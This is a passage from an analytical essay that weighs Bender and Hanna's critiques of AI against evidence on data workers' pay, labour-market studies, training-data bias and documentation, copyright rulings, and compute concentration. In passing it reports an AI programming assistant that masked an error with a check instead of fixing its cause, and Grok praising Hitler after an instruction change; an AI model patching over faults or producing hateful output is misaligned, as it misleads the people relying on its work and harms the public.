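That explains why someone has to do the job, but not why it should pay so little. The companies could have argued more convincingly that the wages were normal for Nairobi, where *TIME* put the minimum wage for a receptionist at $1.52 an hour, although receptionists don't spend their days reading about child abuse. OpenAI could have made counselling and shorter shifts a condition of the contract, even if it left the wages to Sama.

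Bender drew on this reporting, and on Karen Hao's, when she criticised human feedback in Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024). She said that companies had obtained this feedback by "making people look at awful stuff for poor pay in Kenya". In Perrigo's report, the Kenyan staff were labelling text for a filter, not ranking a chatbot's answers. People who rank ordinary answers, such as two soup recipes, may also be badly paid, but they do not run the same risk of trauma.

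### Data work since then

By 2025 there was evidence of insecure data work in rich countries too. TechEquity, the campaign group that Bracy leads, and the Communications Workers of America surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A union and a campaign group ran the survey, and its 160 respondents may not represent the whole workforce.

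Even a decent hourly rate brings in little money if a worker gets few hours. Reporters supported by the Pulitzer Center collected thousands of job advertisements from Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka. They concluded that the platform was recruiting many people it had little work for, so that it would look big enough to win lucrative contracts. The workers then bear the financial cost of waiting for work.

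Nobody knows how many people do data work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli estimates more than 160 million, according to Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* (August 2026). That is close to Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany's 2021 estimate of 163 million profiles on all online freelancing platforms, which also offer design, programming and other work. Fewer than 20 million of those profiles had ever led to a job, so probably far fewer people regularly earn money from data work than Casilli's estimate suggests.

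Workers have begun to sue the intermediaries. In California, contractors sued Scale AI, a large supplier of data work, over wages in December 2024 and over psychological harm the following month. Scale said it would defend itself vigorously. In May 2025 other workers sued its competitor Surge AI, alleging that it wrongly classed employees as independent contractors. These cases are about who counts as the employer, and therefore who owes workers overtime or sick pay.

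In September 2025, *WIRED* reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their conditions. OpenAI had said much the same about Sama. This may be legally correct, but the client also influences conditions through the price it pays and the deadlines it sets.

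In their 2022 Noema article *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Gebru, Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli had already called for workers to organise across borders. When Hendrix asked about progress in 2025, Hanna mentioned the African Content Moderators Union, as well as an association of data labellers and an international project supported by the union federation UNI. She admitted that membership was small and that organising was hard when conditions differed so much between countries. An outsourcing firm that faces a strike in Nairobi may also be able to move the work elsewhere.

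Meanwhile, developers have been hiring better-qualified people. More ratings from amateurs do little to improve a model that already writes fluent prose, but a lawyer can identify its errors in interpreting a contract. Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers, physicists and software engineers for AI companies, was valued at $10 billion and had annualised revenue of $500 million in late 2025, according to a report that Bender cites. The company said its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. In her lecture, Bender mentioned OpenAI's statement that 260 physicians had annotated 600,000 outputs for its health product, or about 2,300 each.

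Bender includes Mercor in her account of "devalued" labour because it makes large profits while its workers have no security. Mercor's average pay, however, is more than 40 times what Sama's Kenyan staff took home. Work at that rate can still be precarious, since a contractor may have no project next month. Bender's claim that data workers are typically paid extremely low wages no longer describes the whole industry, but it remains well supported for many workers in poorer countries.

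### How a bad replacement can still cost people their jobs

Bender and Hanna's claim about people who don't build AI systems is more restrained than many predictions. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes*, they write that AI will leave most people in their jobs but make those jobs a lot worse. They think the promise of doing without staff attracts executives but is greatly exaggerated, and that the harm comes when executives act on it anyway. In December 2025, Bender told the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* that companies could use AI as an excuse to harm workers in many ways.

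Hanna described several of these to Hendrix. Employees may have to supervise a chatbot or work around its mistakes, or colleagues in other jobs may have to do the extra work. Employers may also lay people off and hire them back as gig workers. She gave an example from Microsoft, where an automated programming assistant had proposed a change to one of the company's projects. The change added a check for an error instead of fixing its cause, and a human programmer then had to work to get proper tests out of the assistant. This happened in the spring of 2025, and such assistants have improved a great deal since, so the example is weak evidence about programming now.

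Translators are a better example. Bender reports that after ChatGPT's release many found their usual work dwindling, partly replaced by offers to correct machine translations. Correcting pays less but is not correspondingly easier. Suppose a translator used to earn $300 for a document that took ten hours, and now gets $150 for correcting a machine's version in seven. The software saves her three hours, but her hourly pay falls from $30 to about $21. A useful tool can therefore leave a worker worse off if the employer cuts her pay by more than the saved time was worth.

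The reviewer at Bentham's Bulldog thought it contradictory to call AI useless and also say that it was replacing writers. Bender and Hanna, in *Beyond the Hype*, say that image and text generators have drastically reduced opportunities for graphic designers, video game artists and journalists. They say the tools cannot do these jobs adequately, but "perform well enough for careers to be cut short". An employer who saves $50,000 in wages and loses $20,000 in sales because the work is worse still gains $30,000, minus the price of the software. Staff can also lose their jobs because an employer wrongly expects replacing them to be profitable.

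Events at the Swedish payments company Klarna were very close to what Bender and Hanna predicted. In 2024 Klarna announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to lower quality. By then Klarna was recruiting people again, in what he called an "Uber type of setup", where agents could log in to work remotely.

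Their reply to the charge of contradiction works if "useless" means worse than a skilled person, but not if it means having no value to anyone. Worthless software could put people out of work only while employers were mistaken about its value. The reply is also less reassuring than the book, because if a tool only has to be good enough to be profitable, each improvement lets employers profitably cut more jobs.

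### What the studies have found

Hanna's main statistical evidence is a Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots might be expected to change, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either measure in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

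The show notes for Bender and Hanna's appearance on the radio programme Techtonic, *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), quote the study's other main results. Users saved only 3 per cent of their time on average, and 3 to 7 per cent of that gain reached them as higher pay. For someone working a 37-hour week, that means saving a little over an hour and earning 0.1 to 0.2 per cent more.

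These results support Bender and Hanna against companies that promised huge gains in productivity, though they do not show that jobs got worse. Hanna told Hendrix that the tools had brought no real increase in productivity, or had created more new tasks than they saved. But only about 8 per cent of the workers reported new tasks, and pay did not fall. The study ends in 2024, and Denmark's strong unions may protect its workers better than most American workers are protected.

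Studies of particular jobs have found larger effects. For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained about 30 per cent, and the most experienced gained little. The software had been trained on the best agents' conversations, and beginners picked up some of those agents' technique from its suggestions.

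In an experiment that the research group METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The 246 tasks came from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Their error is a good reason to distrust workers' own estimates of time saved, including those in the Danish survey. The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, because METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI was now speeding programmers up, although the effect was hard to measure because some were unwilling to take on tasks without AI.

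The most worrying findings concern people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, so a bad year at a technology company cannot by itself explain the gap.

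Lichtinger and Hosseini found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using the employment histories of workers at about 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI began to employ fewer junior staff than firms that did not, mainly because they hired fewer rather than because they dismissed more.

Other researchers have found little change. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compared recent changes in the mix of occupations in the American workforce with those that followed the arrival of personal computers and the internet. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it did then, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80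 per cent said that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a study of the whole workforce could easily miss a fall in employment among young workers. If people under 26 make up 8 per cent of an occupation and their numbers fall by 13 per cent, total employment in it falls by only about 1 per cent. The cause of the fall among young workers is also uncertain. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Companies that want to save money may also stop hiring beginners first, regardless of AI. The payroll comparison addresses part of this problem but cannot rule out a general move away from junior staff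 in the same occupations.

In these studies, Bender and Hanna's assurance that AI will not replace most people's jobs has held up fairly well for people who were already employed, but it may be wrong for people looking for their first job. An employer that hires fewer of them need not record any dismissals. The customer service study does not show that beginners are safe, because an assistant that makes each beginner more productive may also let a company employ fewer of them. Most of this evidence comes from before 2026, when agents became capable of much longer tasks.

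### Workers' share of American income

American workers are receiving a smaller share of national income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

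Labour's share of income has been declining, with interruptions, since about 1970, and economists have attributed the decline to weaker unions, foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The decline therefore does not prove that AI is transferring money from workers to owners. The share can also fall while pay rises. If total pay rises by 4 per cent and total income by 6 per cent, a share of 50 per cent drops to about 49.

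AI could also be reducing labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When companies spend heavily on data centres, chipmakers earn large profits but employ relatively few people, so profits grow faster than wages. That would support Bender's argument that the gains go to a few companies, but it would not show that chatbots had made anyone's job worse. To separate the effect of this spending from the effect of using AI at work, economists would have to compare pay in occupations and firms that use AI heavily with pay in similar ones that do not.

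### What the Hollywood writers won

Bender and Hanna's main example of successful resistance is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which shows how workers can limit what employers do with AI. Pay from streaming services was one of the main issues. Bender and Hanna, crediting John Lopez of the union's AI working group, also describe a fear that studios would use AI to pay writers less. Writers earn much less for rewriting a script than for producing an original one, so a studio could have a chatbot generate a bad first draft, then hire a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate, even if the writer had to replace nearly everything.

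The contract removed that incentive. Under its terms, AI could not count as a writer, and a studio could not treat generated text as source material when working out a writer's pay or credit. A writer given a chatbot's draft would therefore be paid as if no earlier script existed. Studios had to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated. Studios could not require writers to use AI, but writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed. The union also reserved the right to argue that training models on its members' scripts was unlawful.

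These terms applied regardless of how well chatbots write. Studios could still generate scripts, but they could no longer use them to pay writers less. The terms did not guarantee work. The union counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, after the strikes and as studios ordered fewer series.

Other unions have bargained over AI. Hanna told Hendrix about contract terms at the publisher Ziff Davis and the legal news service Law360, and about a technology committee set up by a union of public service workers in Pennsylvania. Few workers can copy the writers' methods exactly. The writers had a long-established union, a contract covering the whole industry, and skills that studios could not replace during a 148-day strike. Translators who work alone for several agencies have none of these advantages, nor do data workers whose clients say that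 someone else employs them.

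## Training data: documentation, whose views it carries, and consent

Data workers supply only a small part of a language model's training text. Most of it comes from people who wrote it for other purposes and never dealt with an AI company. Bender objects that this text gives too much weight to the views of people who already have power, that its contents are poorly documented, and that companies took it without asking. A developer could address one of these objections without addressing the others. For example, it could publish an exact list of the books it copied, which would improve the documentation, but it would still have copied them without permission.

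### From the internet to the training set

Bender and colleagues argued that the sheer amount of text on the web doesn't make it representative, because some people's words drop out at each of four stages.

For their views to enter the training data, people must first get online. Internet users are younger than the general population and more likely to live in rich countries, and some of the sites that developers value most have an even narrower set of contributors. Bender and her co-authors cited surveys in which women and girls made up at most 15 per cent of Wikipedia's editors. Some people who do get online later leave or stop posting. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent them.

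A crawler, a program that finds pages by following links, is less likely to find a little-known blog where older people discuss age discrimination than a site with thousands of incoming links. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men, and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29.

Finally, developers filter the data they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to keep pages that resembled GPT-2's data, Wikipedia or a collection of books, so the taste of Reddit's users influenced the new model too. Google's researchers cleaned another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words concerned sex, and one was "twink", a slang term among gay men, so the filter removed harmless conversations along with pornography.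 Lauren Klein adds in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* that such a filter removes criticism of the listed words and discussion by people who want to reclaim them.

Small losses at each of four stages add up. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a population, and each stage keeps the group's text at 70 per cent of the rate at which it keeps everyone else's. After four stages, the group's share has fallen from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent.

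The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. The Reddit figures describe the people who chose the links, not those who wrote the pages, and a young man may well link to an article by an older woman. The co-authors also had no measurement of what the filters removed.

### What an audit of C4 found

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published that measurement a month after "Stochastic Parrots" was presented, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an audit of C4. Margaret Mitchell worked on both papers. Google's researchers made C4 from a snapshot of the web taken in April 2019 and used it to train Switch-C, the largest model in the "Stochastic Parrots" list. The finished dataset held 365 million pages, and the word list had removed another 30 million.

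Only 31 per cent of the removed pages that the auditors sampled fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The auditors read a sample of these and judged 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" and 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

They also used software to sort pages by dialect. The word list removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. This supports the co-authors' suspicion about filters, though the software learned dialects from tweets and may have misjudged longer, more formal pages.

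The word list, however, explains little of the shortage of African American English in C4. The dialect made up 0.07 per cent of pages after filtering and, judging from the removal rate, only about 0.11 per cent before. It would have been almost as rare without the word list, so most of the loss must have happened earlier, unless the software missed many such pages. Many Black Americans also write online in standard English, so a count of dialects does not measure how much of their writing C4 contains.

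The pages were just as unevenly distributed by country. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 per cent of them. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, 340 were hosted in India and three in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some Indian and Nigerian writers use American servers, so the gap in authorship is smaller, but probably still large.

### Bias and language coverage since then

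Developers have become much better at stopping models from expressing stereotypes. In one question from BBQ, a standard test, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the model must answer which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. The passage contains no evidence either way, so the right answer is that it cannot be known. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 answered more than 99 per cent of such ambiguous questions correctly.

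Models can hold prejudices that such tests don't cover. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models short passages in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials, they convicted these speakers 69 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' statements about Black people more polite when race was mentioned, but had not removed this hidden prejudice. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the effect may be smaller now. The result still supports the 2021 paper's warning that testers find only the biases they think to test for.

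It is harder to establish that models carry one dominant world view. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) compared the answers of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. On whether they would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those of Russians and Vietnamese and furthest from those of the Dutch. These are not the American views a critic might predict from American web pages. But PaLM's answers about religion changed when Johnson asked how *un*important it was instead of how important, so the model may have no settled view to measure.

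Language coverage has improved a great deal since GPT-3, for which only 7 per cent of the training text was in languages other than English. In 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 on professional translations of an exam in school and university subjects, and the model scored about 91 per cent in Spanish and 81 per cent in Yoruba. Other developers' models do worse. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) tested 36 models on the same questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Speakers of poorly resourced languages get a useful but weaker product. These exams test knowledge, and a model could pass one in Yoruba while reflecting little of how Yoruba speakers see the world.

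### Value-lock

Bender and colleagues also expected models to fall behind social change. They used the term "value-lock" for the danger that software built on a language model would keep older, less inclusive language in use. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and went back to connect earlier cases with new ones. A model trained beforehand would have learned to treat the same deaths as separate incidents. Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain models often enough to keep up.

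The largest companies have kept their models more current than that. Anthropic's Claude 3, released in March 2024, was trained on text up to August 2023. Claude Opus 4 came out 14 months later and was trained on text up to March 2025. Chatbots can also look up recent events on the web, and a company can change how its chatbot talks without retraining it. In July 2025 xAI gave its chatbot Grok a standing instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction. A model's values turned out to be easier to change than the co-authors feared, which raises the separate problem of who gets to change them.

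Their argument holds up better for the text itself, because a dataset with a recent cut-off date can still consist mostly of older pages. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92 per cent of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019, a period in which much public language changed. If a community asks others to stop using a word, a model trained a year later will still learn mostly from pages that use it. Developers can give newer pages more weight or train the model further on chosen examples, a remedy the co-authors suggested, but someone still has to notice the change and decide whether to follow it. Retraining also does not help a movement that journalists ignored, since there may be little text about it to learn from.

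### Generated text and small languages

Developers who collect new web pages now also collect text generated by earlier models. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that generated material made up about 30 per cent of the internet in 2025. They fear that this material will crowd out small languages through model collapse, the gradual loss of quality or variety when models learn from other models' output. A model reproduces common patterns more readily than rare ones, so the next model's training data contains fewer examples of the rare ones, and that model reproduces them even less.

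A language with little text online has less protection against this. If people have written a million pages in it, a million generated pages make up half the total, while the same number would be a tiny share of the English total. In one theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues use, cutting a system's error tenfold takes ten times as much text if people wrote all of it, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic. Speakers of a small language may not have that much text. They may also have to publish generated pages to stop their language from shrinking as a share of the web, which would damage the data they are trying to protect.

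Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment is weak support. They used GPT-2 to measure how predictable sentences were in several European and Asian languages, added sentences that it had generated, and saw the languages' scores move closer together. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained almost entirely on English. The scores for Swedish and Polish moved most, and those languages are not especially short of text.

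Critics of the collapse theory point out that in many experiments researchers discard the human text after each round, which no sensible developer would do. Models can stabilise if developers keep the old text and add to it. Jarvis and colleagues accept that this may protect English, but doubt that it protects languages that had little human text to begin with.

In 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition at the request of Kenneth Wehr, who ran it. He had found that people who did not speak the language had filled it with faulty machine translations. Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text for many small languages, so a developer who trained a model on those pages would have taught it bad Greenlandic.

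### Could anyone document this much text?

To avoid documentation debt, Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could afford to document thoroughly. One objection is that this rule would have prevented most useful language models, because their abilities came from the quantity of text. If "thoroughly documented" means that a person looks at every page, one person spending a minute on each page and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,000 years to get through C4, a dataset that is small by current standards. Under that definition, the rule would prevent models that translate, write captions or answer questions in Yoruba, and Bender and colleagues did not count that loss.

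The rule is less drastic if documentation can consist of statistics and samples. Dodge and colleagues recommended recording where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. In C4, they found that the largest single source was Google's patent site, and that over a tenth of the patents came from countries that require filing in a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them. They also found that a question-answering model trained on C4, when it had to pick between two ethnic groups, tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent near "Arab". Articles from Al Jazeera had no such gap. They did not claim to have proved what caused the model's bias, but they could look for a cause only because they had access to the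 text.

Their audit is partial evidence against the 2021 paper, because the audit documented a very large dataset two years after the dataset was created. But by then developers had already trained models on text from which the word list had removed a lot of African American English. The auditors also could learn little about who had written the pages, because most websites do not record that information.

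Later projects have documented far more text from the start, showing that developers can train on trillions of words and still disclose their sources. The *Common Pile* (2025) contains 8 terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, with a record of its 30 sources. It is 14 times the size of GPT-3's training set. The two 7-billion-parameter models its makers trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. Also in 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of open models trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 per cent of the text is in languages other than English, and the developers published how they collected and filtered it. Neither project's models match the leading commercial ones, but both projects have much smaller budgets, so the comparison cannot show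 how much documentation reduces performance.

### What companies disclose

Most large companies tell the public very little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was 41. Companies averaged 15 per cent on questions about the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages, which was the lowest average for any topic, and eight of them scored nothing. The table gives the share of points each company earned.

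| Company | How it got the data | What the data contains |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models but reveal little about the text they were trained on. IBM got full marks, which shows that a company can answer these questions, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand answers before they buy.

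The average score in 2024 was 58, but the fall since then overstates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues made many questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Companies' willingness to take part is a better measure. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits are one reason for the secrecy. Authors can use a company's list of sources to find out whether they have grounds to sue.

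The European Union has tried to overcome this reluctance by law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required anyone who releases a new general-purpose model there to publish a summary of the training content. For models released earlier, the deadline is August 2027. The official template includes the main public datasets, a general account of licensed and private data, and a list of the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of text taken from them. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin imposing fines in August 2026.

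A newspaper can use such a list to find out whether a developer copied its site. The summary is much less useful to a novelist, because it does not name individual works, or to a blogger whose small site falls outside the top 10 per cent. It also gives researchers no access to the text, so they could not repeat the kind of audit Dodge and colleagues carried out. The rule only partly meets Bender's demand for documentation, but it requires more than most companies in the index were disclosing voluntarily.

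### "Data theft" and fair use

The 2021 paper's section on training data criticises developers' choice of text but does not discuss whether the people who wrote that text agreed to its use. Bender's emphasis changed after ChatGPT's release. In a joint statement in March 2023, she and her three listed co-authors named "massive data theft" among the real harms of AI.

American courts have been considering the narrower question of whether copying text for training is fair use, an exception to copyright that lets people copy without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh four things: the purpose of the copying and whether it turns the work into something new, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that some training would qualify and some would not,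 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

The next month, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training and the collection of books. He held that training Claude on books was fair use because it transformed them, much as a reader learns to write by reading. Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought. But it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, which he held was not fair use.

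In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta against 13 authors, mainly because they offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win, since a model can flood the market with competing books even if it never copies a sentence. The two judges disagreed about the main issue, although both found for the developer on training.

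Anthropic settled the remaining claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal costs. The company agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the settlement gave it no licence for future training. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the court's approval to July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That description is misleading, because Alsup had already ruled the training lawful and the payment was for how Anthropic had obtained the books. A company that had bought and scanned the same books would have owed their authors nothing under his ruling.

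The first decision from an appeals court, however, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search tool for lawyers using material based on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court held that copyright protected 2,243 headnotes and that using them to train a competitor to Westlaw was not fair use. Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

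Mills reads the decision as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If other courts agreed, most chatbot developers would struggle to defend their training as fair use, because publishers now sell such licences. But the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool found passages from court opinions rather than writing new text, and it competed directly with the product whose headnotes it had drawn on. A chatbot trained on novels differs in both respects. Lawyers expect authors and publishers to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in other lawsuits soon.

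*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the question remained open as of November 2026. District court rulings do not bind other judges, and the Third Circuit covers only three states and the US Virgin Islands. New cases keep arriving, including one that Canadian news publishers brought against Anthropic in October. Mills says the publishers also accuse the company of bypassing technical protections.

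### What is unlawful and what is wrong

"Theft" is the wrong legal term. The US Supreme Court held in *Dowling v. United States* (1985) that a man who sold bootleg Elvis Presley records had not dealt in stolen goods, because infringing copyright does not deprive the owner of the work. As a moral complaint, "theft" means that companies took something valuable from people without asking or paying, which can be true even when the copying is legal.

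Copyright protects the owner of a text, who is often not its writer. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. The deal makes Google's use of the posts lawful, but Reddit did not ask its users individually or share the money with them. Academic publishers have sold access to their authors' work in much the same way. Such licences do not solve the problem if the writer's consent is what matters, and they favour companies that can afford them. European law treats an owner's silence as permission, since companies may copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out.

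The best defence of training without consent is that people have always learned from one another's writing without asking, and that one person's posts contribute almost nothing to a model. The comparison with a human reader is weaker when a company copies millions of books and sells a product that competes with their authors. The small size of each contribution justifies a small payment, but it doesn't justify paying nothing. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write the training text, even at modest wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Companies don't owe that much, since most people wrote the text for their own reasons and were often paid for it at the time, but the estimate does show how heavily the product depends on work the companies didn't pay for.

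Many website owners have begun to refuse consent. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms now restricted crawling. News sites and other well-maintained sources were the most likely to block crawlers. Stricter consent could therefore make the first of Bender's complaints worse, because the remaining text may be less reliable and less varied.

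Bender and colleagues proposed seeking out under-represented communities and choosing carefully what to include in training data. Klein doubts that any community, or even a group of communities, could own and govern as much text as a large language model needs. It is easier for a community to manage the data for a smaller system. In New Zealand, for example, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked people in its community to record themselves reading aloud, and collected 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language, and has kept control of them instead of selling them to technology companies.

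## Concentration of power: who can build the systems and who decides how they are used

Te Hiku Media can keep control of its recordings partly because the system it built from them is small. Building a general chatbot takes far more text, computing and money than a community broadcaster has, and Bender argues that this gives power to the companies that can afford to do it. She and her co-authors write about power in three senses: the means to do research on language models, control of the market for them, and authority over workers, pupils and people who rely on public services once software makes decisions about them. One can exist without the others. For example, a government could run a harsh benefits system on cheap software that dozens of firms could supply.

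### Who can afford the research

In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, an interview from early 2021, Bender said that if a whole research field concentrates on one expensive method, anyone without the computing power is "just cut out". The 2021 paper noted that Strubell and colleagues wanted governments to pay for computing that researchers could share.

The evidence supports Bender on the largest models. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

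A rough calculation shows why. Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a threshold for identifying the most powerful models, about 300 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of that size would take 69 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. A university group with one eight-chip server would need almost 1,000 years. These figures cover only the final run, and the experiments before it can take more computing, as they did for Olmo 3.

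### Better methods or more computing

In December 2026, however, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). By algorithmic progress he means better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

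Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, that "most" may leave out the largest models. But Kaplan's data include a clear case of progress without a better underlying model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, they scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains without changing how well the original model predicted text.

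Bender and her co-authors expected developers to keep building larger models for as long as size improved performance, and they warned against relying on size as the main source of progress. Kaplan's statement supports the warning, because better methods turned out to improve models a great deal. It also means that size is a worse guide to what a model can do than it seemed in 2021. However, companies used the better methods to improve general-purpose language models rather than to move towards the small, documented datasets that the paper recommended.

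Nor does the statement mean that researchers without money can now compete. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since someone has to test each new idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

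In this model, a university with as many researchers as a company, and equally good ones, but a thousandth of the computing power would progress at about 4 per cent of the company's speed (0.001^0.45). The exponents are assumptions, so the result is only an illustration of how scarce computing can hold back a team even when its models improve through better ideas.

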